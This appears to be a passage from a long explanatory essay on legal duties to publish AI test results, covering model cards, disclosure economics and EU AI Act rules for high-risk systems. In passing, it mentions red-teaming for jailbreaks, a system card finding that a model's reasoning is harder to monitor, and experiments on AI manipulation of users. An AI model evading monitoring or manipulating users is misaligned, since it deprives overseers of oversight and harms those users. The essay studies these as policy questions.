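# Publishing AI Test Results as a Legal Duty for High-Risk and Manipulative AI

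## What is an AI test report, and who is it for?

An AI test report is a document that explains how testers examined an AI system and what they found. It can run from a page or two to hundreds. Some developers publish theirs on a website, while others give them only to customers or keep them on file until an inspector asks. For most of the practice's short history, nobody had to write one, but that has begun to change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, found that developers' efforts to manage risk remain mostly voluntary but that a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into legal requirements.

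Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act. *Article 3*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. In the European Commission's example of a CV-screening tool, the developer is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer.

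The CV tool is also a high-risk AI system, because hiring is one of the sensitive areas that the Act lists, along with credit, education, policing and border control. Safety parts of regulated products can count as high-risk too. A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks, including writing, translating, programming and answering questions, and other companies build products on top of it. A CV tool may well run on such a model, in which case the tool's provider and the model's provider both have something to test.

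### Kinds of test

The simplest measure is how often a system is right. Testers check this with held-out data, which are examples the system did not learn from, so it cannot score well by memorising the answers. A good example is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. It tests the software that British police use to match a photograph of an unknown person against the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in a reference set of about 180,000, and the right person ranked first in 3,510 of them.

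That is close to perfect, but it leaves out most of what a person in the database would want to know, so the laboratory also compared groups. The software gives every possible match a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold below which it returns nobody. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the reference set, so the correct result was no match. With the threshold at 0.8, the software wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software then found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the set. This rate was higher for Asian subjects (98%) than for White (91%) or Black subjects (87%). The software's accuracy therefore depends on the threshold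 and the group, which gives whoever chooses the published figure a lot of freedom.

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, specialists try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of it, by people inside and outside the company and by AI models that OpenAI trained as attackers. They looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. In one test, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and can change tactics after reading the model's answers. The model passes only if it resists every attempt, which is a much stricter standard than an average success rate. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, it would resist all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time.

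Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually one number. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Such a number omits details of the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on a benchmark called MATH. The score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the benchmark, within a collection of tests called Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score may come from different questions.

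Testers need human participants to measure how a system affects its users, which none of these tests measures. In a typical experiment on persuasion, some people read an argument written by an AI, others read one written by a human, and the researchers compare how much each group's opinions change. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence and manipulation. Recruiting participants and getting their informed consent makes this kind of test slower than running a benchmark overnight.

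### Process and outcome

A test report has two parts, process and outcome, which can be published separately. The process part covers who the testers were, what they examined and how. The outcome part covers the scores, the failures and any fixes the developer made afterwards.

The National Physical Laboratory documents its process thoroughly. It names the software and its version number, the customer (the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry), and the international standards it followed. It also reports that the 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and gives the level of statistical significance at which it counted a difference between groups as real.

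After the test, the Home Office said that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That outcome is hard to interpret on its own, because a test on too few people will often find no significant difference even when one exists. The laboratory warned that a smaller group of volunteers would have made its own test less able to reveal differences. A reader has to see how the new algorithm was tested to know whether it is fair or the test was too weak to detect bias.

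Mistakes in running a test can also change its results. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Readers know this because the card has a public change log.

A developer can just as easily leave the opposite gap, describing at length how many experts attacked a model and for how many weeks, without reporting how often they succeeded.

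### Four readers

The deployer has the most practical use for a report, since it can choose between products or decline to buy one. A police force that had the laboratory's figures could set the threshold at 0.9, or have officers check more carefully when a search for a Black woman returns a match. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) names hospitals, schools and public agencies among the institutions that lack this kind of information about the models they depend on. But a deployer that has the information may not act on it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents indicating that forces knew of the bias but successfully lobbied to keep using the system, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

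A regulator can compare the results with the legal requirements, question the organisation responsible, and in some cases order changes or impose a fine. To do this, it needs details that most other people would find dull or confusing, and sometimes ones that a company would not want its competitors to see.

Few members of the public will read 18 pages on "true positive identification rates". They mostly learn about a report from a journalist, campaign group or elected official who has read it. When the facial recognition results came out, the police and crime commissioners who oversee English and Welsh forces explained them to the public. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues put the finding in one plain sentence, then remarked on the report's technical language and criticised how the tool had been put into operational use. A person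 harmed by a system may use the results more directly, as evidence in a complaint.

Independent researchers are the readers who can check whether a report is right. If the testers disclosed enough, researchers can rerun a test or compare its results with those of a rival product. The laboratory made comparison easier by using the same photographs as a 2022 test of another company's software.

These readers want different documents. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and built two views of the same record, one for researchers and one for policy readers. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, likewise recommends disclosure at several levels, from something like a food nutrition label to full technical detail.

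### Publishing, handing over, keeping on file

A legal duty to "report" test results can therefore mean three different things. If the developer must publish the results, anyone can read them without asking or giving a reason. If the developer must hand them over, a named recipient gets them, either automatically or on request. If the developer must only keep them on file, nobody outside the company sees them until someone with the legal power to request them does so. The EU AI Act imposes all three duties, for different documents about the same high-risk system.

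There are reasons not to publish everything. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards, for example, is useful to attackers as well as regulators. The NTIA thought some sensitive information should go only to trusted groups, including government.

But a right to request a document is little use to someone who does not know the document exists. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of Britain's data protection regulator, said on December 5 that her office had learned of bias in the technology only the week before. The office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, but none of them had mentioned the bias, so it did not know to ask. According to Liberty Investigates, the bias had by then been known for more than a year.

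### Two other duties called "transparency"

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She talks to the bank's chatbot, a credit-scoring system rates her, and the bank turns her down. Three separate duties could apply, and people call all of them transparency.

One is to tell her that the chatbot is a machine. *Article 50* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026). Another is to explain the refusal. When a decision with legal effects on a person is based on the output of a high-risk system, the AI Act gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. The deployer, here the bank, must provide it on request.

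Neither the label nor the explanation would show her how often the scoring system misjudges applicants, or whether it misjudges women more often than men. Only a test can establish that, because errors of this kind become visible only across thousands of cases. A bank could label its chatbot and explain every refusal while using a scoring system that nobody had tested.

The Act uses "transparency" in the titles of both the article on telling people about chatbots and the article on giving test results to deployers, which makes the two duties harder to tell apart.

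### From model cards to legal duties

The modern AI test report descends from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a group of mostly Google researchers. They observed that makers of electronic components supply datasheets showing performance under different test conditions, while developers of machine learning models supplied nothing comparable. They proposed a "model card" of one or two pages, with nine sections covering the model's basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

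The central demand of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is that developers break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex together. There was a precedent in medicine, since the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trials to report results by group since 1998. One of the paper's two examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. It was wrong unusually often when it labelled an older man as smiling, a flaw that an overall error rate would have hidden. The other is a model that scores online comments for "toxicity". Its first version handled comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and a later version did much better, so the paper calls for a new card with every release.

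Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, and they wanted outside audits as well.

Developers adopted the idea and expanded it. A product often contains several models, so a card for one of them may not describe the product people use. Meta proposed "system cards" for whole systems in February 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is an example of such a system. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes it as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. Companies now use "model card" and "system card" loosely for the document they publish with a new model. The GPT-6 Astra card is much longer than two pages. It covers jailbreaks, teenage users, hacking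 ability and the company's own internal use of the model. It also includes some unwelcome results, such as the finding that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

All of this was voluntary, and the NTIA found that developers who cited the same Mitchell paper produced model cards of very different depth. Meta listed the sources of training data for its first LLaMA model, with percentages, but for LLaMA 2 it offered little more than a phrase about publicly available data. Five years after the original proposal, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wrote that there were still no mandatory requirements for model cards.

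The EU AI Act changes that for high-risk systems, although the document it requires has a different name and a narrower readership. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must give deployers instructions for use that include the accuracy they tested for and the circumstances that could lower it. The instructions must also include performance for specific groups of people, which is Mitchell and colleagues' main request, but only "when appropriate". These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products.

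## How is publishing test results supposed to change what developers do?

A test report makes an AI system safer only if someone acts on it. For example, a bank might switch to another credit-scoring system, or an engineer might repair a fault because the results will soon be public. Researchers have studied disclosure laws for decades in markets for food, cars, chemicals and loans, and much of their theory applies to AI with some adjustments.

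### From a report to a better system

In the best-known account, disclosure changes what companies do by changing what people buy. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, describes this as an "action cycle". The government makes a company publish facts about its product. Buyers read and understand them and change what they buy, and the company notices and improves the product.

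Suppose two companies sell credit-scoring systems, and one system wrongly rejects women twice as often as men. Publishing that figure helps only if banks see it, care about it and are free to switch. The company that loses their business then has to realise that the error rate, not the price, was the reason. The Transparency Policy Project, the research group that Fung, Graham and Weil direct, adds that the buyers' reaction must matter to the company and reach its managers in a form they understand.

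Even then, disclosure may not achieve its purpose. Fung and his co-authors give the example of shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels change what people buy without reducing heart disease. Likewise, if the test reports covered only sex, banks could replace the system that misjudges women with one that misjudges older applicants.

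Developers may also fix faults before anyone reads the results. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research finding that some American chemical companies cut their toxic pollution when they had to disclose it, before the public and press responded. This route has far fewer steps, because a manager only has to expect that somebody might read the report. But the manager may improve the reported number without fixing the fault. The paper also warns that hospitals that must disclose some aspects of patient safety may let other risks grow, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. A developer that must publish its score on one benchmark has a similar reason to train for that benchmark.

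Regulators and courts can use a report as evidence. American banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes how regulators can weigh those figures when a bank asks permission for a merger. The figures matter in that case because the regulator can refuse the merger.

Finally, outsiders can check what a developer claims. Everyone else who uses the results, including banks and judges, depends on these checks because false figures would mislead them. When *Full Disclosure* came out, nobody systematically audited the toxic pollution data that companies reported in the United States, so nobody knew for sure how accurate the data were. Outside groups also turn technical data into rankings that other people can use, but Weil and colleagues note that a group's agenda may differ from that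 of the people it claims to represent.

The buyer of a high-risk AI system is often not the person it harms, which is mostly not true of cars and cookies. When a bank's system wrongly rejects a good customer, the bank loses a little business, but the customer may lose a house. The British police forces that lobbied to keep a biased face-matching tool were its users and had reasons to like it. When buyers' interests differ this much from those of the people harmed, informed buyers may do little, and more depends on regulators, courts and outside critics.

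### When silence gives the worst away

Developers may not need a law to make them publish test results, since those with good results already have a reason to do so. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the theory that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will disclose voluntarily, which is known as unravelling.

Suppose five developers sell similar systems, which score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety test. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they will pay more for a system they believe is safer. If nobody publishes, buyers can only assume the average, 70, for every system. The developers with 80 and 90 lose money by this, so they publish. Buyers then know that the other three have 50, 60 and 70, an average of 60, so the developer with 70 gains by publishing. The remaining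 two average 55, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. Buyers can then work out that the last developer has 50, even if it doesn't publish.

No group of developers can keep withholding their test results, since the best among them always scores above the group's average and gains by publishing. If the AI market really worked this way, a legal duty to publish would change almost nothing, because the only score left to disclose would be the lowest, which everyone had already guessed.

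Unravelling depends on several conditions, though. Every developer must have run the test, and buyers must know this. Developers must be able to prove their scores, and the scores must measure what buyers care about. Publishing must cost almost nothing. If it cost as much as six points of safety are worth, the developer with a score of 60 would stay silent, because publishing would gain it only five points. Buyers must also notice which developers haven't published and assume the worst about their scores.

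Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop the assumption that every firm knows how dangerous its product is. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and only one of each pair has run the test. Buyers cannot tell a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test. The five untested systems average 70. If the tested developers with 50 and 60 also stay silent, the seven undisclosed systems average about 66, which is better than either developer could get by publishing. Their two systems can, in Polinsky and Shavell's phrase, "ride on the coattails" of the untested ones. The tested developers with 70, 80 and 90 publish, and the unravelling stops there.

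AI also strains the assumption that a score is exact. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a published score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark, meaning how well its questions still tell the strongest models apart. The bias can arise because test questions leaked into the training data, or because the developer tuned the model to the test. As models improve, they all get the easy questions right, so B falls and the noise grows. If B halves, the noise term doubles. A developer whose model deserves a 60 might then report a 75 without lying, and buyers who knew this would pay less for a high score, which weakens the reward that drives unravelling. Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers publish their procedures but protect the questions currently in use.

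### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple laboratory game to test whether people really assume the worst when someone withholds information. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The other, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs, to compare what people expected with what happened.

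Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders withheld bad news because they expected this. Their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

The same credulity would badly mislead buyers about the five developers. If buyers assume every silent developer scored the overall average of 70, the two that scored 50 and 60 have no reason to publish, and buyers overrate them by 15 points on average.

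A laboratory game is much simpler than buying software, and a hospital's purchasing department might be warier than a volunteer. But a hospital buys such a system only once in several years and may never learn how often the system was wrong, so it gets little of the feedback that teaches people to distrust silence. A column on VoxEU about the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. One way would be a public register with a blank beside each developer that had published nothing. A duty to publish would remove the guesswork, provided that developers obeyed it.

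### When disclosure works, and the case that it does not

Fung, Graham and Weil began their research as sceptics. They ended it as what they call pragmatists, because some of the policies they studied were clearly effective and others were costly failures. In *Full Disclosure*, they conclude that disclosure works best when the underlying problem has six features:

- A lack of information causes much of the harm, and somebody is able to supply it.
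- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- It is practical to explain the risk to the public.
- The people who receive the information have the will, the ability and the understanding to choose better.
- The companies that disclose are able to improve.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

AI fits some items on this list better than others. Missing information is clearly part of the problem. For example, nobody told the British data protection office about the bias in police face-matching software. Agreement on measurement is harder to reach, and figures for that same software differ widely.

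People affected by an AI system often cannot choose a different one. A job applicant, for example, cannot pick the CV-screening tool that an employer uses. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little impact, partly because workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use something else. A bank or hospital has more choice, but it needs the test results when it is deciding what to buy. Los Angeles puts a restaurant's hygiene grade in the front window, where diners see it before they decide to eat there. The equivalent for a hospital would be an error rate in the bid documents, in the same format for every bidder, rather than deep in a long PDF on the developer's website.

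Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think the whole approach of mandating disclosure is a mistake. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the longer argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred that require disclosure, and surveyed the empirical research on whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules regularly fail, and that the failure is inherent in the technique.

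Their explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick a problem that disclosure can solve and say clearly what companies should disclose. Companies must interpret the rule, gather the data and resist burying it. Readers must then find the information, understand it and use it to make a complicated decision they may never have faced. If five steps each had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

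The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a response to their later book, objects that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their argument is also narrower than their titles suggest. Their main examples are a borrower with a loan contract, a patient facing surgery, a shopper with pages of terms and a suspect hearing the police read out a list of rights. In each, a layperson gets a standard document and has to make an unfamiliar choice. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on ordinary chatbot users to protect themselves by reading system cards. It is much weaker against a report for a regulator with technical staff or for researchers who will rerun the tests, and it barely applies to a developer who fixes a fault to avoid publishing it.

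### How a duty to publish can reduce testing

Another worry is that the duty will discourage testing, because a firm that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell model this with a numerical example. A firm sells a product that costs nothing to make. Of its potential customers, 90% value the product at 5 and 10% at 7. The expected harm to a customer is either 4, with a probability of 25%, or 6, with a probability of 75%, and the firm must run a test to learn which. Testing costs 0.2 for half of all firms and 1 for the rest. Customers bear the harm themselves, so they will pay no more than the product's value to them minus the harm they expect.

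Suppose first that the law makes firms publish any test results. Customers expect a harm of 5.5 from an untested product, so only those who value it at 7 will buy. The firm charges them 1.5 and makes 0.15 per potential customer. If it tests and finds the lower harm, it can charge 1, sell to everyone and make 1. If it finds the higher harm, it has to say so, and it makes 0.1 by selling to the few at a price of 1. Testing therefore brings in 0.325 on average, 0.175 more than not testing. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so no firm tests and there are no results to publish.

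If firms can stay silent about their test results, customers can't tell a firm with a bad result from one that never tested. They therefore expect a harm of 5.71 from any silent firm, which leaves that firm with a profit of 0.129.

| | Firms must publish | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Average profit with a test, before paying for it | 0.325 | 0.346 |
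| What the test is worth to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |

When firms may withhold their results, a test is worth more than 0.2 to them, so the firms with cheap tests go ahead. Being allowed to stay silent makes testing more attractive because a bad result does the firm less harm and because firms that never test look worse. One in four of the firms that test gets a good result and publishes it, and customers who would otherwise have stayed away buy a worthwhile product. Total welfare, after subtracting the cost of the tests, is 0.163 per potential customer, compared with 0.150 under the duty to publish.

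The gain is small and depends on the numbers used. When Polinsky and Shavell raise the chance of low harm from 25% to 80%, firms with cheap tests run them under either rule, and the duty to publish does better, at 0.79 to 0.70. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better, so their model shows that a duty can backfire, but not that it usually will.

AI developers have to run many tests anyway to build a working model. The tests they are most likely to skip are probably those they don't need and might regret running, such as a comparison of error rates between ethnic groups or an experiment on whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

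The law can require the test as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell accept in principle that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should make them disclose all of it. But they doubt whether regulators know enough to specify the right tests. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

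A list of required tests can miss a lot. If a rule had required only the most basic accuracy test, the police face-matching software would have received a near-perfect score despite its bias. The list therefore needs regular revision, and a developer that knows of a risk outside it should have to disclose that risk too, even though this brings back some of the incentive not to look for risks. To enforce such a rule, a government would also have to find out what a developer knew, which may require subpoenas and testimony under oath.

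Another solution is strict liability, which would make firms pay for all the harm their products cause, even if they had been careful. Customers in the model would then no longer need to know the risk, because they would always be compensated. Prices would reflect whatever the firm had learned, good or bad, and a disclosure law would make no difference. This is much harder to arrange for AI. A woman wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring system may not know that it made a mistake, and she would need the test results to prove that it misjudges women in general.

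### Reporting, standards and approval

A law that requires developers to test a system and report the results still lets them sell one that did badly. Two stricter kinds of duty prevent this. A standard sets a minimum that every system must meet, while an approval rule forbids sale until an authority has reviewed the evidence and agreed, as with new medicines in the United States. If the minimum is 70, the five developers from earlier would fare quite differently under each.

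| Duty | Who decides what is safe enough | When | What happens to the systems with 50 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score | Each buyer | At or after release | They stay on sale, with their scores visible |
| Meet a standard of 70 | Whoever writes the standard | Inspectors may check only after release | Their developers must improve or withdraw them |
| Obtain approval | A public authority, one system at a time | Before release | They do not go on sale until they improve |

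A standard protects people who never read a report, including those who have no say in which system a bank or employer buys, which is a large advantage for high-risk AI. *Full Disclosure* gives the example of leaded petrol. The US Congress could have required a label and let drivers choose, but it imposed a ban because some communities would otherwise have remained more exposed to lead, which can cause serious neurological damage in children. But under a standard alone, a developer that scores 90 on a test has no advantage over one that passes with 70, whereas published scores let buyers reward the higher scorer.

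Approval catches a bad system before it harms anyone, but it also delays good ones. The delay would matter a great deal for AI because developers keep changing their models after release, and the authority would have to decide which updates need a new approval.

Both stricter duties also require more agreement about measurement than reporting does. The National Physical Laboratory could publish face-matching results at two thresholds and leave readers to weigh false matches against missed ones. Whoever sets a legal minimum has to settle that trade-off for everyone. Weil and colleagues advise policymakers to look beyond disclosure when no agreed measure exists, but a numerical standard would need an agreed measure too. An outright ban on a practice may be easier to write, although inspectors would still need a way to recognise the practice.

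Governments can combine these duties, and Fung, Graham and Weil think they should use disclosure to complement other rules. The grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, for example, depend on health inspectors. For AI, published scores could help a regulator decide where to set a minimum, since it needs to know what existing systems can achieve. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, however, fear that disclosure drives out better regulation. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need a serious response and then what kind of response would help. A legislature that has just passed a reporting law may be tempted to skip that work.

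## What does the EU AI Act require for high-risk systems, and who sees the results?

The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a duty to report and something close to a standard to meet. They must satisfy requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and document how they tested. The results go into several documents with different readers. These are easiest to trace in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes.

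Suppose a company tests a credit-scoring system on the records of 6,000 men and 4,000 women who all repaid their loans. The system would have rejected 240 of the men and 360 of the women, so its wrongful rejection rate is 4% for men, 9% for women and 6% overall. The company wants to sell the system to a bank in 2028, when the Act's duties for credit scoring will apply. Who will see those three rates?

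### The provider sets the pass mark

Article 9 requires the company to test before it sells, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Here the metric could be the share of good customers whom the system rejects, and the threshold the highest share that the company will accept. Fixing both in advance stops the company from choosing, after the test, whichever measure makes the system look best. This matters because a small change of threshold was enough to make the false matches in the British police's software disappear.

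The Act sets no numerical threshold, though. The company must choose a threshold "appropriate to the intended purpose", ensure its system has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It makes these judgements itself, and for most high-risk systems nobody else reviews them before sale. If the company had decided in advance to accept wrongful rejections of up to 10%, its system would pass.

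The company cannot leave women out of the test, because Article 10 requires test data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the bank will use the system. It must also examine its data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Ethnic bias is harder to test for because the tester needs each applicant's ethnicity, which EU data protection law specially protects. The Act lets providers use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. The July 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers, so the bank could run its own check but is not required to.

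### The file that holds everything

All three figures belong in the technical documentation, which the company must complete before it sells the system. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts", the test logs, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A company that ran five tests therefore may not include only the best report, and an inspector can see from the signatures whom to question.

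The company must also explain why its metrics suit the system and state the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. This file would contain nearly everything useful to a researcher who wanted to check the 6% figure.

But researchers have no right to see the file. The company keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market, and gives it to a market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request. Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The authority may request only data that it strictly needs, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider, the file stays on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it.

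The company remains free to publish its own test reports. The Act just gives it no reason to.

### What the bank receives

The bank gets the instructions for use. Under Articles 13 and 15, these must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so the bank will see the 6% if the company measured accuracy by wrongful rejections.

It may not see the wrongful rejection rates of 4% for men and 9% for women. The technical documentation must include accuracy for specific groups "as applicable", and the instructions must include performance for such groups "when appropriate". Both phrases are vague, and the company interprets them first. Leaving the figures out would be hard to defend in this case, because the instructions must also describe known circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. Wrongly rejecting women more than twice as often as men seems to be a clear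 example of such a risk. A smaller gap, or one affecting a group the company considered marginal to its market, would be easier to omit.

The bank has no right to the test reports, logs or data, although it could ask for them in the contract. It must use the system according to the instructions and monitor how it performs. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority.

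Different rules apply to results that come in after the sale. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the company learned that its system had led to illegal discrimination against women, it would normally have to report this to the market surveillance authority within 15 days. The Act does not require anyone to publish the report.

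### Who checks before the sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this alone. It checks its quality management, reviews its technical documentation, and checks that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which contains no test results, and applies the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that the product complies with EU rules.

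The same procedure covers systems used in hiring, education, benefits, policing and migration, unless they are biometric. Biometric systems, which include face matching at a distance and emotion recognition, may have to go through a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the technical documentation, can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and can demand more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. When the biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

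AI in regulated products goes through whatever assessment the product's own law requires, which may or may not involve a notified body.

The first outsider to read the credit-scoring system's test reports may be an inspector who arrives after a complaint. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed areas, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

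### How an accuracy figure reaches the public

The EU database shows the public the information that providers must register under Section A of Annex VIII, including a name, an address and a description of the system's purpose. It has no entry for accuracy, and providers do not upload test reports to it.

But item 12 on that list is "electronic instructions for use". Under Article 71, the registered information is public and should be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Since the instructions must declare the system's accuracy, the 6% becomes public. The Act doesn't provide for a shortened public version, so if the instructions include the figures for men and women, those become public too.

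This indirect route could be quite valuable, because a researcher could download the instructions for every registered credit-scoring system and compare them. But the comparison would often fail because each provider chooses its own metrics. One might declare that its system wrongly rejects 6% of applicants who would have repaid, and another that its system classifies 94% of all applicants correctly. These figures sound equivalent, but the second also includes applicants who would not have repaid.

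The route is also closed for some of the most sensitive systems.

| Kind of high-risk system | Where the provider registers it | Can the public read the instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Education, hiring, credit, insurance, benefits, courts, elections | Public part of the EU database | Yes |
| Biometrics outside policing, migration, asylum and border control | Public part of the EU database | Yes |
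| Policing, migration, asylum and border control, including biometrics | Restricted part of the EU database | No |
| Critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply | At national level | The Act does not require it |
| Safety parts of regulated products | No duty to register in this database | Not through this database |

"Elections" in the first row refers to AI systems meant to influence how people vote. The Act lists these systems as high-risk, separately from its ban on certain manipulative techniques.

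Entries for policing and migration systems are hidden from the public and also contain less information. Providers do not upload the instructions, the declaration of conformity, or the description of what data the system uses and how it works. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can open the restricted part, and they would find no accuracy figures there. If a police force in the EU used face-matching software with the same bias as the British tool, the force should learn of the bias from the instructions, and a supervisor could request the technical documentation. The public would depend on one of them to disclose it.

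Providers may test a system in real-world conditions before it goes on the market, and these trials have their own entries in the database. Each entry contains a summary of the test plan but no results, and only the authorities can see it unless the provider agrees to make it public.

### The deployer's own assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it applies to the bank. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they risk, how staff will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

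The bank must take account of the provider's instructions when it describes the risks, so the test result ought to influence a decision at this stage. A bank that reads "9% of women" has to write down what that means for its customers, and it may then decide to review every rejected woman's case again. If the instructions gave only the 6%, the assessment would probably miss the problem.

The bank sends its completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, and the public never sees it. Only deployers that are public authorities have to register their use of a system in the EU database, and their registration includes a summary of the assessment's findings. Other deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital of the Act published on the Future of Life Institute's website. A benefits agency that used a similar scoring system would have to publish a summary, and could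 not lawfully use a system that the provider had failed to register. Police and migration authorities do not have to supply the summary, even to the restricted part of the database.

The Act sets no minimum length for a summary and does not require figures, so it is hard to predict how informative a summary will be. An agency could write only that "some groups may face a higher risk of error."

The table shows who can see each piece of information about a system in one of the listed areas.

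| Information | Deployer | Market surveillance authority | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed test reports and logs | No right to see them | On reasoned request | No |
| Overall accuracy | Yes, in the instructions | Yes | Yes, if the system is in the public part of the database |
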